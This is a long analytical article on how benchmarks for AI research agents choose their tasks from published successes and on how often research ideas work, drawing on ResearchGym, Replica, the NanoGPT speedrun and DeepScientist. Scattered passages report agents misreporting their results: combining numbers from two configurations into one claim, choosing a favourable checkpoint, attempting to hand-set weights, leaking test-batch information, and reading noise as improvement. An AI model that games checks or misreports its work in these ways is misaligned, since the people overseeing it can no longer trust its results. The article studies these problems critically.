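The original papers often made only small improvements. The gain was 1.3 points on learning new classes and 0.015 on the first time-series measure, where the baseline's standard deviation was 0.013. Garikaparthi and colleagues dropped some papers because the improvement was only a point or two, but several of the tasks they kept have margins about that size. An agent that has to win by a significant margin may therefore be attempting something the original researchers did not do either, which makes one success in 15 weaker evidence against the agent than it first appears.

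Garikaparthi and colleagues also ran two newer agents once on each task, with twice the time and money. Codex with GPT-5.2 averaged 0.62 and Claude Code with Opus 4.5 averaged 0.24, counting tasks without a valid result as zero. Codex debugged better, but the team found that both agents had much the same trouble as the main agent in carrying a project through.

### Whether knowing the direction helped

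In a further test, Garikaparthi and colleagues gave the agent a short description of the idea they had removed. This should have helped a lot if the agent's main problem was choosing a direction.

On the task of learning new classes, the agent implemented the idea faithfully and reached 78.5 percent accuracy, slightly below its best run without the hint. On the reinforcement learning task, it understood the plan to train a model to generate extra experience, but its generator never produced any data, and its average return was 71. The hint helped it do much better on the materials-science text, though still worse than the baseline. Garikaparthi and colleagues conclude that carrying out ideas was a bigger obstacle than coming up with them.

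Each task had only one hinted run, so the comparison is rough, but it is evidence that selecting successful directions did not help this agent very much. An agent that can't build a working version of an idea gains little from knowing that the idea works. The advantage should be larger for agents that are good at implementation, and agents have improved at implementation faster than at most things.

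The run logs also contain some false reports of success. On the image and text task, Claude Code tested two configurations. One scored 79.0 percent at finding text from images, the other scored 79.3 percent at finding images from text, and each scored 0.1 percent in the opposite direction. The agent reported the two high numbers as results of a single method. Garikaparthi and colleagues caught this when checking the runs and discarded the result.

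In other runs, when returns were near zero, the agent predicted that they would improve substantially. It usually blamed poor results on the settings or too little training, and seldom questioned the approach. That attitude is somewhat justified in ResearchGym, because the baseline can be beaten.

### The case for rediscovery tasks

The main reason for using published results is still that they come with an answer to check against. Wang and colleagues describe the usual alternatives as having a language model judge the agent's paper or reducing research to a single number on a leaderboard. Garikaparthi and colleagues add that agents can get good scores from a language model judge with superficial novelty, and that such judgements correlate poorly with how ideas turn out in experiments. A published answer seems better than either alternative for measuring whether an agent can carry out research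 once somebody has chosen the direction.

Low scores are also informative because selecting published findings makes the tasks easier. The agent works on a question that somebody has already answered, and it often has the right datasets and a working evaluation script. If it still fails most of the time, it's unlikely to do well on a mixture of directions that includes many dead ends. An agent with a 7 percent hit rate would produce at most 7 true successes per 100 directions of similar difficulty, even if every direction worked.

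A low score on ResearchGym does not rule out that an agent could be a useful research assistant. An agent that chose its own projects might pick ones easier than those in conference spotlight papers, and might succeed more often. Small, unexciting improvements are much easier to find than methods that beat a strong baseline.

High scores can't support a similar argument, because an agent can have a high hit rate and still have a low yield. The defence was therefore strongest for the agents of 2025, which mostly failed, and it weakens as agents improve.

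### Training agents on successful papers

Benchmarks like these can also become training data. Wang and colleagues suggest building thousands of verified tasks and training agents on them with reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat behaviour that earned a high score. Selection would then affect how agents behave as well as how people measure them.

Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) trained an agent in a closely related way in *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*. They built Replica, a set of 310 tasks from 100 well-known papers. In each task, the agent gets a paper with one results figure removed and has an hour and a share of one GPU to reproduce the figure, usually in a smaller version of the experiment. The paper's text remains, so the agent normally knows the claimed result. Replica is therefore closer to replication than to rediscovery, but its tasks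 still come from published successes.

Falck and colleagues used 242 of the tasks, all from machine learning papers, to train an agent called Faraday. Faraday is a fairly small language model that plans the work and passes the programming to Codex. For each task, they collected eight attempts, scored them, and adjusted the model to make the better attempts more likely. They tested Faraday on the other 68 tasks, which came from papers that apply AI to other sciences. It outperformed both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 60 percent of these.

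A language model scores each attempt on five criteria and averages them:

- how closely the figure resembles the original
- how well the result supports the paper's claim
- whether the experiment really tests what the paper describes
- how well the agent used its computing budget
- whether it acted with scientific integrity

An attempt scores higher on the first two criteria, resemblance and support, if it agrees with the paper. Suppose two attempts are equally careful and honest, but only one gets the published result. In the extreme case, that attempt would score 1.0 and the other 0.6, with nothing for resemblance or support. Training would then make attempts that agree with the paper more likely. This is mostly what we want when the paper is right, since a failed replication then usually means that the agent made a mistake, but it also penalises an agent that correctly finds that a paper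 is wrong.

Falck and colleagues acknowledge that some published results will not replicate, but say they have largely avoided the problem by using well-regarded, highly cited papers. They estimate that the papers accepted at ICML, ICLR and NeurIPS could supply 36,000 tasks a year. They say they would need judges that can recognise when a result doesn't replicate, and agents that report it honestly, before expanding Replica in this way.

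### Whether such an agent would learn to expect success

An agent that earns rewards only on successful papers could learn that every direction works if one tries hard enough. Within the training tasks this would be correct. Suppose that an attempt at a good idea fails 70 percent of the time because of bugs or poor settings, and that an attempt at a dead end always fails. A good idea then has a 0.7³, or 34 percent, chance of failing three times in a row. If every idea in training is good, the agent should keep going after three failures. If only one idea in ten is good, the chance that this one is good after three failures is:

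(0.1 × 0.343) / (0.1 × 0.343 + 0.9) ≈ 4 percent

At that point a sensible researcher would probably move on to another idea. An agent that had learned from the first situation would persist too long in the second. It might also start to prefer analyses that produce the expected result, which would be worse, because other people might believe it.

This might not happen, because the rubric penalises cheating and Faraday seems to have learned some good habits. In one task, from a 2002 paper, a network must learn to produce a regular signal. When training failed at first, Faraday's coding tool tried to set the network's weights by hand, but Faraday stopped it and found a training procedure that worked. Codex, working alone, steered the network towards the desired behaviour and then chose a favourable point in training to report. Falck and colleagues chose their examples from the tasks where Faraday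 was furthest ahead, so these may not be typical. Across all the training tasks, Faraday scored about the same as Claude on the integrity criterion.

The example could also worry someone thinking about dead ends. Faraday kept trying training procedures until one gave the result in the paper. That was the right thing to do because the result was real. If it had been false, Faraday might eventually have found a procedure that seemed to confirm it by persisting in the same way.

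An agent might also learn to treat a request to reproduce a famous figure differently from a question about whether a new idea is any good, since the two prompts are very different. It could then be confident about the first without becoming overconfident about the second.

Falck and colleagues report no experiment testing whether training on successful papers makes an agent expect success. Their closest experiment uses twenty altered tasks, ten of which change the paper's claim, usually by reversing it. For example, the paper that introduced Adam, a popular training algorithm, has a figure showing training can become unstable without one of the algorithm's correction steps. In the altered version, the text and figure indicate that the step is unnecessary. Faraday scored higher than Codex on 19 of the twenty tasks, which Falck and colleagues treat as weak evidence that it can innovate. They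 caution that they never checked the judge's scores on such tasks against human opinion.

The experiment was designed to test whether Faraday could handle a result it hadn't seen before, so it did not measure how often Faraday reported that an altered claim was wrong. If the original Adam result holds in that setting, an honest agent should fail to support the reversed claim and explain why. An agent that expects success would look for conditions in which the reversed claim appears true, and it would score higher for doing so.

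A direct test would train two copies of the same model, one only on papers whose results hold up and the other on a mix that includes false claims and dead ends. Correctly reporting a failure in that mix would earn full marks. The experimenters would then give both copies new dead ends and compare how often each reported a finding that wasn't there and how much computing time it used before giving up.

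## The NanoGPT speedrun: what being told the direction is worth

Garikaparthi and colleagues made only one run per task when they described the missing idea to their agent. A much larger comparison of agents with and without hints comes from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Contestants use a machine with eight H100 GPUs to train a 124-million-parameter model, the size of the smallest GPT-2, until its loss on held-out web text falls to 3.28. Anyone can submit a faster training script, and contestants usually start from the current record's code.

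The original script took 45 minutes. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, counted 77 records by 36 contributors between May 2024 and March 2026, which brought the time down to 1.43 minutes. Contestants took most of the early improvements from published papers and software libraries. METR classified only one of the first 20 records as an original invention. It was Muon, a new *optimizer* (the rule that turns a model's errors into changes to its weights), which AI companies later used to train much larger models.

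### Nineteen tasks from a list of records

In *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, Zhao, Magka and colleagues (2025) turned the first 21 records into 19 tasks. In each task, the agent gets the training script from one record and has to write a faster one, which the team compares with the next record. They left out one record that came only from a software upgrade.

The agent may also get a hint about how the next record was set. The hints come in three kinds: pseudocode, a prose description, and a mini-paper. A language model drafted them from the actual code changes, and the team checked and corrected the drafts.

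The score is the *fraction of speedup recovered*, or FSR:

FSR = (old record's time − agent's time) / (old record's time − new record's time)

For example, Muon cut the record by 6.5 minutes, from 31.4 to 24.9. An agent that cuts the 31.4-minute script to 28.8 minutes has saved 2.6 minutes, so its FSR is 2.6 / 6.5, or 40 percent. An unchanged script scores zero, and one that runs in less than 24.9 minutes scores more than 100 percent.

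The formula depends only on time, so an agent that never thought of Muon could get full marks by saving 6.5 minutes another way. The formula also gives every record the same weight. The first task covers a saving of 13.6 minutes and the last a saving of about 3.5 seconds, so an agent that saved one second on the last task would score 28 percent.

FSR is undefined when nobody has found an improvement, because its denominator is then zero. A designer therefore couldn't add failed ideas to this benchmark without also changing how it is scored.

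### Results from 2025

Zhao and colleagues tested four models, which are now old, with five methods of searching for a better script. They did 6,840 runs of up to 20 hours each. Without hints, no agent had an average FSR above 20 percent. The table shows the lowest and highest average FSR across the five search methods for two of the models.

| Hint | o3-mini | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | Below 20% | Below 20% |
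| Pseudocode | 40–43% | 7–20% |
| Prose description | 16–26% | 6–10% |
| Mini-paper | 12–25% | 9–20% |
| All three | 24–46% | 24–41% |

The highest score, 46 percent, came from o3-mini with all three hints and its best search method. o3-mini's average score across the five search methods was slightly higher with pseudocode alone (41 percent) than with all three hints (36 percent).

DeepSeek-R1 generally did worse with a single hint than with none. Zhao and colleagues suggest that it tried to make the complicated changes described in the hint and wrote code that didn't work. With no hint, it often left the script almost unchanged, which did no harm. More information didn't always help o3-mini either. One record depended on a new software library, and explaining the library in the prompt lowered o3-mini's score on that task from 10 to 6 percent.

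The benchmark also starts agents on each task with the human contestants' script, however badly they did on the previous one. Zhao and colleagues removed this advantage by making o3-mini continue from its own code, with all three hints. It recovered about 60 percent of the first speedup, about 20 percent of the second, and none of the third. When it started the second task from the human script, it had recovered about 60 percent. Restarting from code known to work therefore helped a lot, even though the agent already had a full description of each step.

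### What the gap measures

The difference between no hint and pseudocode, at least 20 percentage points for o3-mini, reflects more than the value of knowing which direction works, because the hints contain much more than a direction. The pseudocode for the first task includes rotary embeddings (a way of encoding word order), a sketch of how to calculate them, a doubled batch size and a new learning-rate schedule. The prose version adds the exact learning rate and the result that the changes together make training converge twice as fast, so an agent given this hint is also told in advance that the changes work.

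The results for different kinds of hint give a rough indication that the agent needed more than a direction. Prose descriptions and pseudocode both name the direction, but o3-mini averaged only about 20 percent with prose, half its score with pseudocode. If the agent had mainly lacked a direction, prose should have worked nearly as well. Similarly, Garikaparthi and colleagues found in ResearchGym that carrying out an idea was harder for the agent than coming up with one.

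But the hints also differ in quality, which confounds the comparison. The prose hint for the first task describes an increase in the learning rate from 0.0015 to 0.0018 as threefold, when it is 20%.

A direction should be worth more to an agent that can implement it. Contestants took the techniques behind most of the early records from elsewhere, so much of their work was finding out which published techniques would help in this script. Many of those techniques probably wouldn't have helped, judging by the re-tests of Transformer modifications. A hint that names the right technique saves an agent from trying the others, but only if the agent could have tested them properly.

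Even the runs without hints benefit from selection. The prompt asks for the shortest possible training time and does not mention a faster record, so these agents had less evidence than those in ResearchGym that they could succeed. But Zhao and colleagues started them only from scripts that somebody later beat, so an improvement of known size was always available.

A 2026 test on a different speedrun, which trains an image classifier, shows how easily this kind of selection happens. According to *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 couldn't improve on the current record of 1.98 seconds, so the testers moved them back to an older script that took 2.59 seconds. This is a sensible way to get a nonzero score, but it replaces a starting point where the agents failed with one where improvement is known to be possible.

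### Newer models

The 2026 speedrun tests with newer models use different tasks from the 2025 tests, so the scores can't be compared directly. The largest of these tests are on the contest's optimizer track, where contestants may change only the optimizer and related settings, and try to reach the target loss in the fewest training steps.

In May, the AI company Prime Intellect ran Codex with GPT-5.5 and Claude Code with Opus 4.7 on the speedrun for about two weeks (*Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun*, 2026). Both agents could read other contestants' submissions. Claude Code got the step count down to 2,930, below the human record of 2,990, by combining and tuning ideas that were mostly other people's. In a separate phase, Prime Intellect required every idea to be new, and neither agent improved on the baseline.

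This may overstate how essential public ideas are, because the novelty rule took away hints and also banned methods that were known to work, including any that an agent might have thought of without help.

In August, for Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, the company cut off internet access instead. It made 153 runs with 18 models and told the agents that a better method existed, but not what it was. They started from a script that needed 3,290 steps, and the best human claim was 2,600, a gap of 690. Claude Fable 5 got down to 2,726 steps:

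(3,290 − 2,726) / 690 ≈ 82 percent

This is the same calculation as FSR, with steps in place of minutes. Opus 5 closed 54 percent of the gap, Kimi K3 52 percent and GPT-5.5 8 percent. These are each model's best runs, and Fable 5's lasted more than eight days. Still, the strongest agents can now recover more than half of a known improvement without being given the direction. Some of the directions may have come from their training data, since Prime Intellect found that all the winning ingredients resembled published methods.

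GPT-5.5 took part in both experiments. It reached 2,950 steps in May, when it could read other people's submissions, and 3,234 in August, when it couldn't. That is a large difference, but in May it also had much more time than the day or so it had in August, along with its own and Claude's earlier results and occasional corrections from the staff.

Guidance also still helps newer models write fast GPU programs, a related kind of work. In *D2K-Bench* (2026), whose models include GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 4.8, expert design guidance increased the share of attempts that were both correct and fast at all three speed thresholds. But an expert's design, like a speedrun hint, gives both the direction and much of the method.

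### A four-arm experiment

A better experiment would give the same agent the same starting script and the same computing budget in each of four arms.

| Arm | What the agent gets besides the script |
|---|---|
| No hint | Nothing |
| Direction only | One sentence naming the idea behind the next record |
| Full method | The idea, with pseudocode and settings |
| Failed direction | One sentence naming a plausible idea that is known not to help this script |

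Suppose the average FSR was 15 percent with no hint, 25 with the direction, 45 with the full method and 5 with a failed direction. The full method would then have added 30 points, 10 from the direction and 20 from the details of how to carry it out. The failed direction would have lowered the FSR by 10 points, presumably because the agent spent time on it instead of on a better idea. FSR is still meaningful in this last arm because the script has a faster successor, and the agent is free to drop the suggestion and look for another improvement.

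With these made-up numbers, a suggestion that works adds 10 points and one that fails subtracts 10. Following suggestions would therefore help on average only if more than half of them were good. Hints taken from a list of records are all good, so we can't use results with and without them to estimate how much advice of ordinary quality helps.

The two one-sentence hints have to be worded alike and carry the same warning that the idea may not help, or the agent could tell which one to trust. To measure the value of certainty, the experimenters could split the direction-only arm and tell half the agents that the idea is known to work.

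They should also ask each agent at the end whether the suggested idea improved the script. Answers from the direction-only arm would give a hit rate, and answers from the failed-direction arm would give a false-alarm rate, which the existing benchmark can't provide.

The experiment would need many runs because the variation between runs is nearly as large as the effect of the direction in the example. In the August tests, two runs of the same model with the same software typically ended up about 54 steps apart after 24 hours, which is 8 percent of the gap to the human record.

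All four arms would still start from scripts that somebody later beat. The experimenters could add runs that start from the current record, where nobody knows whether an improvement is achievable, and measure the seconds saved instead of calculating FSR. METR points out that starting from the latest record also prevents an agent from copying a later solution it saw in training.

### Where the missing failures could come from

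The contest's repository is not an obvious source of failed directions. Its front page, as copied by Ecosyste.ms, lists the records and links to their training logs. METR says the contest has a survivorship bias problem because failed ideas don't appear among the records. Unaccepted submissions may include some failures, but contestants have little reason to submit a script that is slower than the record. METR could not tell how many failed attempts preceded even the four records credited partly to AI agents.

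Agents' logs are more promising. Prime Intellect published about 10,000 run logs from its May experiment, along with the agents' notes and the new ideas that didn't work. It also published the full traces of the August runs. *Prime Agent* (Karten, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes one run in which Kimi K3 did roughly ninety screening experiments and set 19 validated records. If a human contestant had done the same work, the public list might show only the 19 records.

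In these logs, an agent's own account of what worked is unreliable. Shi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Endedness Bench*, checked 310 logged experiments from speedrun runs. Only 16 percent of the results that the agent read as improvements beat the best result so far. Repeating the same configuration changed the loss by more than most of the agents' modifications did, so many apparent gains were luck. The 16 percent is the share of claimed improvements that were real, so it can't be converted directly into a false-alarm rate.

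The agents' negative verdicts were much more accurate. Only 1 percent of the experiments they read as showing no improvement had beaten the best result so far. But an idea can still be good even if an experiment with it shows no improvement. Early in the May experiment, the agents gave up on SOAP, another optimizer, and Prime Intellect doubted that they had tested it fairly. Both agents' best recipes later included a form of SOAP, so a task designer who had labelled it a dead end after the first phase would have been wrong.

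The same thing happened in August, when Grok 4.5 twice gave up on a useful normalisation method because of bugs in its own code.

Parts that the agents removed from a finished recipe may be better candidates. In May, Prime Intellect had them take out one component at a time to see whether each was still needed. In the most thorough round, which also involved retuning some settings, removing harmful components improved the record by about 20 steps. A designer could put one of these components back, tune it properly, and run it with several random seeds to confirm that it doesn't help. The task would have to specify the exact script, because the result may depend on the rest of the recipe. In August, for example, Opus 5 set a new record by returning to a setting it had already tried to tune in an earlier recipe.

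## DeepScientist and other projects that counted their failures

Measuring what share of research directions succeed requires counting the ones that failed. Papers seldom include enough information to do this, and Li and Chen (2026), in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*, point out that researchers have trouble reconstructing their own reasons later. Counting is easier with AI agents because their software logs every run. Several teams have published how many ideas their agents tried and how many worked. The success rates range from under 1 percent to over 80 percent, mostly because the teams counted different things.

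### DeepScientist: 21 advances from 5,000 ideas

In *DeepScientist*, Weng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) give the most complete count of failures. They ran an agent for about a month on three problems: finding which agent in a team of language models caused a failure, making a language model produce text faster, and telling AI-written text from human writing. For each problem, they chose a strong recent method as the baseline and reproduced it by hand before the agent started.

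DeepScientist looks for limitations in the current method and proposes ideas for overcoming them. A language model scores each idea from 0 to 100 on usefulness, quality and how much there is to learn from trying it. The system adds the three scores and picks the idea with the highest total. A coding agent then builds it into the baseline's code and runs the experiment. If the result beats the baseline, the idea counts as an advance.

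The agent generated about 5,000 ideas, tested about 1,100 and made 21 advances, which gives two success rates:

21 / 5,000 ≈ 0.4 percent of ideas generated

21 / 1,100 ≈ 1.9 percent of ideas tested

To see whether the filter helped, Weng and colleagues also tested 100 randomly chosen ideas on each of the three problems and reported a success rate of effectively zero. If random ideas worked as often as the selected ones, the chance that all 300 would fail was about 0.3 percent, so the filter very probably helped. But if only 0.4 percent of ideas worked, 300 random tests would still find none about 28 percent of the time. Some of the 3,900 untested ideas may therefore have been good, so 0.4 percent is a minimum for the share of ideas that would have worked.

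Many of the tested ideas never got a fair test. Experts examined 300 of the failures and found that about 60 percent had stopped early because of implementation errors. Nearly all the others ran but gave no improvement. Only this second group could count as dead ends. If the sample is representative, about 430 of the 1,079 failures were completed tests, and the success rate among completed tests was:

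21 / (21 + 430) ≈ 5 percent

Even this figure may be too low, since code can run to the end and still contain a bug that makes a good idea fail, as happened to Grok 4.5 on the NanoGPT speedrun.

The bar for an advance was also fairly low. The definition has no minimum margin, and the best method for faster text generation improved on the baseline by only 1.9 percent, from 190.25 to 193.90 tokens per second, though the other gains were larger. DeepScientist wrote five papers about its methods, and three human reviewers gave them an average of 5.00 out of 10, close to the 5.08 average for all submissions to ICLR 2025. No paper averaged 6, the reviewers' score for a borderline accept. The targets in ResearchGym had to impress conference reviewers much more, so the share of ideas that could become such a target is probably well below the 1.9 percent that counted as advances.

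DeepScientist cost about $100,000 in total, or roughly $4,800 for each of its 21 advances, while the model usage for one test cost about $20. A rediscovery task made from one of those advances would leave out nearly all of this spending.

### Jr. AI Scientist: about ten ideas for one success

In *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report*, Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues (2025) gave their agent a similar job. They gave it a published paper with its code and asked it to improve the method and write a new paper. They used three baseline papers and wanted one successful idea for each. This took about ten ideas. People rejected some of them before testing, and others failed to beat the baseline.

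One in ten is several times DeepScientist's rate, but each idea also got many more chances. Once the agent had a working version, it could make up to 50 attempts to improve it, and it stopped as soon as one attempt beat the baseline. Suppose an idea had no real effect and each attempt had a 5 percent chance of beating the baseline by luck. If the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one apparent success would be:

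1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92 percent

The real attempts weren't independent, and nobody measured the chance of succeeding by luck, so this only shows how easily repeated attempts can produce a false success. Miyai and colleagues say their agent may have found some of its solutions by chance.

They also caught gains that came from invalid methods. One task was to distinguish images of familiar categories from images of unfamiliar ones. The test program processed the two kinds in separate batches, and the agent repeatedly wrote code that adjusted each image's score using the rest of its batch. The adjustment therefore depended on which kind of image the batch contained, information the method would not have in ordinary use. Counting every score above the baseline as a success would have included these invalid gains.

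### Getting an idea to run and getting it to help

In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured separately whether ideas ran and whether they beat a baseline. They built a system that turns a written idea into code and runs it. Language models proposed ideas for training a small model in the NanoGPT setting and for improving a model's mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning.

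When Claude Sonnet 4.5 implemented its own ideas, 90 percent ran on the NanoGPT problem and 84 percent on the mathematics problem. When GPT-5 implemented Claude's ideas, 78 and 42 percent ran. Counting crashes as bad ideas would have made Claude's ideas look worse when only the model implementing them had changed.

Most ideas that ran were not obviously useful. On the mathematics problem, the baseline's accuracy was 48.0 percent. During a longer search, ideas that needed new code averaged between 44.5 and 46.5 percent, depending on the model that proposed them. The best of these reached 67.4 percent, and an idea that only changed settings reached 69.4 percent. We can't tell from the averages how many ideas beat the baseline, because a few very bad runs can lower an average a lot. Si and colleagues released the records of their runs, so someone could count the ideas that did.

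One of the failures resembled a published success. Sonnet proposed rewarding a model for giving varied answers to the same question, which Si and colleagues note is very similar to a recent paper. When their system tested what appears to be this idea, accuracy fell to 19.2 percent. A grader who only compared ideas with papers, as in *Reconstruction*, could have marked the proposal as a rediscovery. The bad result doesn't refute the paper, because the system measured variety crudely, by word overlap between answers.

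### Ideas that people carried out

Using human programmers removes much of the doubt about whether ideas were implemented correctly. An earlier study, *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), recruited 43 researchers to carry out one idea each. Experts had written 19 of the ideas and a language model had written 24. All were for new ways of prompting language models and were meant to take no more than three months. The researchers chose a topic but not the idea, so they couldn't pick the most promising one. They spent an average of 103 hours on their projects, and each wrote a short paper whatever the result.

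Reviewers scored the ideas before and after the experiments. For expected effectiveness, the AI ideas scored 6.00 out of 10 beforehand and the human ideas 4.83. Afterward, the AI ideas fell to 4.13, while the human ideas barely changed, at 4.78. The difference between the two final scores could easily be chance, but the larger fall for the AI ideas was statistically significant.

This is the best of these studies for learning what happens when competent people test ordinary ideas. But the published results are mostly average scores, such as 4.78 for effectiveness, which don't show how many ideas worked. Someone could use the papers and code to count how many methods beat their baselines. A few participants developed their projects into conference or workshop submissions, and a task designer who looked only at those would miss most of the 43 projects.

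### Small changes to a working program

Andrej Karpathy's *autoresearch* is a simpler system that looks for small improvements rather than new methods. An agent changes the training script for a small language model, trains for a few minutes and keeps the change if the score improves. The next change has to beat the improved script. Fortune (2026) reports that one two-day run included 700 experiments and found 20 improvements, a rate of 2.9 percent. The commentary site Garry's List reports 29 kept changes in 276 experiments, or 10.5 percent, for a run on a larger machine. The two accounts cover the same project around the same time and may overlap, so adding their counts could include some experiments twice.

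Luck can look like improvement here too. If every change were useless but had a 3 percent chance of passing by luck, 700 experiments would produce about 21 kept changes. A larger model trained 11 percent faster with the 20 changes, which is better evidence. At least some of them must have been real improvements, though we can't tell how many.

The highest success rate comes from a system with an obvious fault to fix. *Omni-SimpleMem* (2026) describes an agent that improved a memory system for AI assistants. On one of its two benchmarks, the agent kept nine changes and reversed two, a success rate of 82 percent. The score rose from 0.117 to 0.598, but the first change alone raised it by 175 percent. That change was a one-line fix for a missing setting that controls the format of answers. Without the setting, answers were about nine times too long.

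### An archive where negative results counted

All these projects were looking for improvements, but a large experiment also gave agents credit for negative results. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes how 35 laboratories ran agents that wrote 936 studies, mostly about small language models, in twelve weeks. People chose the topics and provided the computers, but weren't supposed to write code or edit the papers.

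Only 22.6 percent of the studies reported support for their main hypothesis. In the literature on fluid equations, by contrast, 93 percent of the articles comparing speeds claimed that machine learning was faster. According to Maier, 552 abstracts contained null results, which is 59 percent if the count covers the whole archive.

These studies can't all be labeled dead ends, because in 68 percent of the abstracts with null results, the agents treated a non-significant result as proof that there was no effect. When an agent turned reviewers' major criticisms into scripts and ran them on the original data, 77 of the 156 criticisms also overturned the study's main conclusion. Those studies had already attracted serious criticism, so we can't assume that half the archive is wrong. Still, a task designer would have to repeat an experiment before using it.

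In the archive, 11 percent of 125 agent studies on continual learning (teaching a model new things without making it forget old ones) proposed a fix that beat the strongest baseline, compared with 76 percent of 166 papers accepted at leading conferences. Some of this gap is presumably due to better human researchers, but reviewers had also selected the human papers, while the agents' failures stayed in the archive. Most of the agent studies only diagnosed a problem, so 11 percent isn't the success rate of attempted fixes.

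On a much smaller scale, Trehan and Chopra (2026) describe four attempts to have agents produce a machine learning paper. Three failed during implementation or evaluation, and a venue for AI-written research accepted the fourth. One success in four attempts is compatible with a true success rate of about 1 to 80 percent.

### The rates compared

| Project | Ideas counted | Baseline | Filter before testing | Bar for success | Rate |
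|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weng and colleagues, all ideas | About 5,000 new methods | Strong recent methods | None | Tested and beat the baseline | 0.4% |
| Weng and colleagues, tested ideas | About 1,100 of these | Same | Language model's scores | Beat the baseline | 1.9% |
| Miyai and colleagues | About 10 per paper | Published method | People rejected some | Beat the baseline within 50 attempts | About 10% |
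| Autoresearch, in Fortune | 700 changes to a script | Best script so far | Agent's own choice | Better training result | 2.9% |
| Autoresearch, in Garry's List | 276 changes to a script | Best script so far | Agent's own choice | Change kept | 10.5% |
| *Omni-SimpleMem*, one benchmark | 11 changes to a program | Program with a serious bug | Agent's own choice | Change kept | 82% |
| Archive, in Maier | 936 agent studies | Varied | People chose topics | Main hypothesis supported | 22.6% |
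| Archive, continual learning | 125 agent studies | Strongest rival method | People chose topics | Proposed a fix that beat it | 11% |
| Trehan and Chopra | 4 paper projects | Varied | Not stated | Paper accepted | 25% |
| Si and colleagues, 2026 | 50 ideas per model | Simple training scripts | None | Code ran | 42–90% |
| Si and colleagues, 2025 | 43 prompting ideas | Varied | Had to be feasible | Reviewers' scores | No count |

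### Why the rates differ so much

A weak baseline makes success much easier. The agent in *Omni-SimpleMem* started from a program with a serious bug, while DeepScientist had to beat methods that good researchers had already worked hard on. In the NanoGPT test by Si and colleagues, the agent's best recipe cut training time from 35.9 minutes to 19.7, but the human record was 2.1 minutes. The same ideas would presumably have succeeded much less often if the agent had started from that record.

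Requiring novelty lowers the success rate because it rules out many changes that would probably work. Weng and colleagues expected a larger gain from combining their faster text generator with an established technique, but they considered this engineering and designed DeepScientist to avoid such combinations. Prime Intellect's novelty rule had a similar effect on the speedrun. Autoresearch, by contrast, could keep any change that helped.

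Filtering raises the success rate among tested ideas without making the original ideas better. DeepScientist succeeded with 0.4 percent of all its ideas, but 1.9 percent of those it tested. Agents can also filter by proposing only safe ideas. Si and colleagues trained a model to propose ideas that scored well when run. By the end of training, 119 of the 128 ideas in a batch were versions of the same two simple changes, up from 51 at the start. The average score rose, but the best score did not. A high success rate can therefore mean that an agent has stopped trying difficult ideas.

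DeepScientist's success rate also depends on how failed code is treated, rising from 1.9 percent to about 5 percent when implementation errors are left out. Newer models write much better code than the ones Weng and colleagues used in 2025, so they should get closer to the higher rate even if their ideas are no better.

The unit each project counts may affect its success rate more than anything else. Jr. AI Scientist's 10 percent is a rate per idea and Autoresearch's 2.9 percent is a rate per experiment, so the two can't be compared directly. If five of Jr. AI Scientist's ten ideas had each used all 50 improvement attempts and failed, its rate per experiment would have been below 0.4 percent.

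Publication bias probably also makes most of these rates too high. The 2025 studies by Si and colleagues and the 936-study archive are partial exceptions, because they would have reported their results even if none of the ideas had worked.

### Which rates fit which rediscovery tasks

DeepScientist is the closest match for ResearchGym, where the agent must invent a method that beats a strong baseline. For ideas that have passed a similar filter, a base rate of 2 to 5 percent seems reasonable, with the higher figure for ideas that someone has implemented properly. The rate should be lower if success means a result good enough for a conference spotlight. Jr. AI Scientist's 10 percent would suit a laboratory that accepts any gain and will try each idea dozens of times.

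In *Reconstruction*, the agent proposes the idea itself, so the success rate per idea generated is more appropriate. That rate would be about 0.4 percent if the agent's ideas resembled DeepScientist's, though a bibliography from a successful paper might lead the agent to better ideas.

The autoresearch rates of 3 to 10 percent fit the later NanoGPT records, which contestants mostly set by making small changes to a script others had already tuned. The rates are probably too low for the earliest records, set when the script was slow and many published techniques were still untried, and they are too high for inventions like Muon.

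The archive's 22.6 percent is harder to apply to FIRE-Bench, where negative answers also count as findings. The figure is a rough guide to how often a suspected effect turns out to exist, which is useful for a question like whether a model is racially biased. But it may understate the share of directions that produce a finding, because some of the other 77.4 percent may have produced interesting negative results.

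None of these rates applies to Replica, whose agents reproduce results from papers they are given. The relevant rate for Replica is the share of published results that hold up, and McGreivy and Hakim's re-runs suggest it can be low in some areas.

There is also no good base rate here for human researchers. Weng and colleagues say that their agent's success rate of 1 to 5 percent mirrors frontier research, but they give no count of human attempts. People discard many ideas after a few minutes' thought or a quick talk with a colleague, and counting those ideas as attempts could lower the human success rate by a factor of ten or more.

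## Predicting which ideas will work, on published and unpublished ideas

If only one idea in twenty or fifty works, a laboratory could save most of its budget by accurately predicting which ones will. Several teams have used language models to make this prediction. A model that learns from published results might learn what makes an idea good, or only what published successes look like.

### Pairs of ideas from the same paper

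*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model can read descriptions of two ideas with the same goal, such as two ways of getting past a chatbot's safety training, and predict which will do better on a set of benchmarks. The winner is the idea that did better on more of the benchmarks. The ideas and results come from papers at leading AI conferences. Both ideas in a pair come from the same paper's results, because scores from different papers may reflect different settings.

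The team collected 6,000 pairs for training and 1,585 for testing. Each test pair includes at least one idea published after June 2024, when the training data for their main model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, ends. Annotators checked the test pairs against the papers in four rounds, and the share of wrong labels they found fell from 11 percent in the first round to 2.5 percent in the last.

To get clean labels, Wen and colleagues dropped ties, along with papers that set out to rethink or understand a topic rather than test a method. This removes some of the most useful failures, because an idea that ties with its baseline has failed to improve on it, and a paper that rethinks a topic may well report that an established method works less well than people thought.

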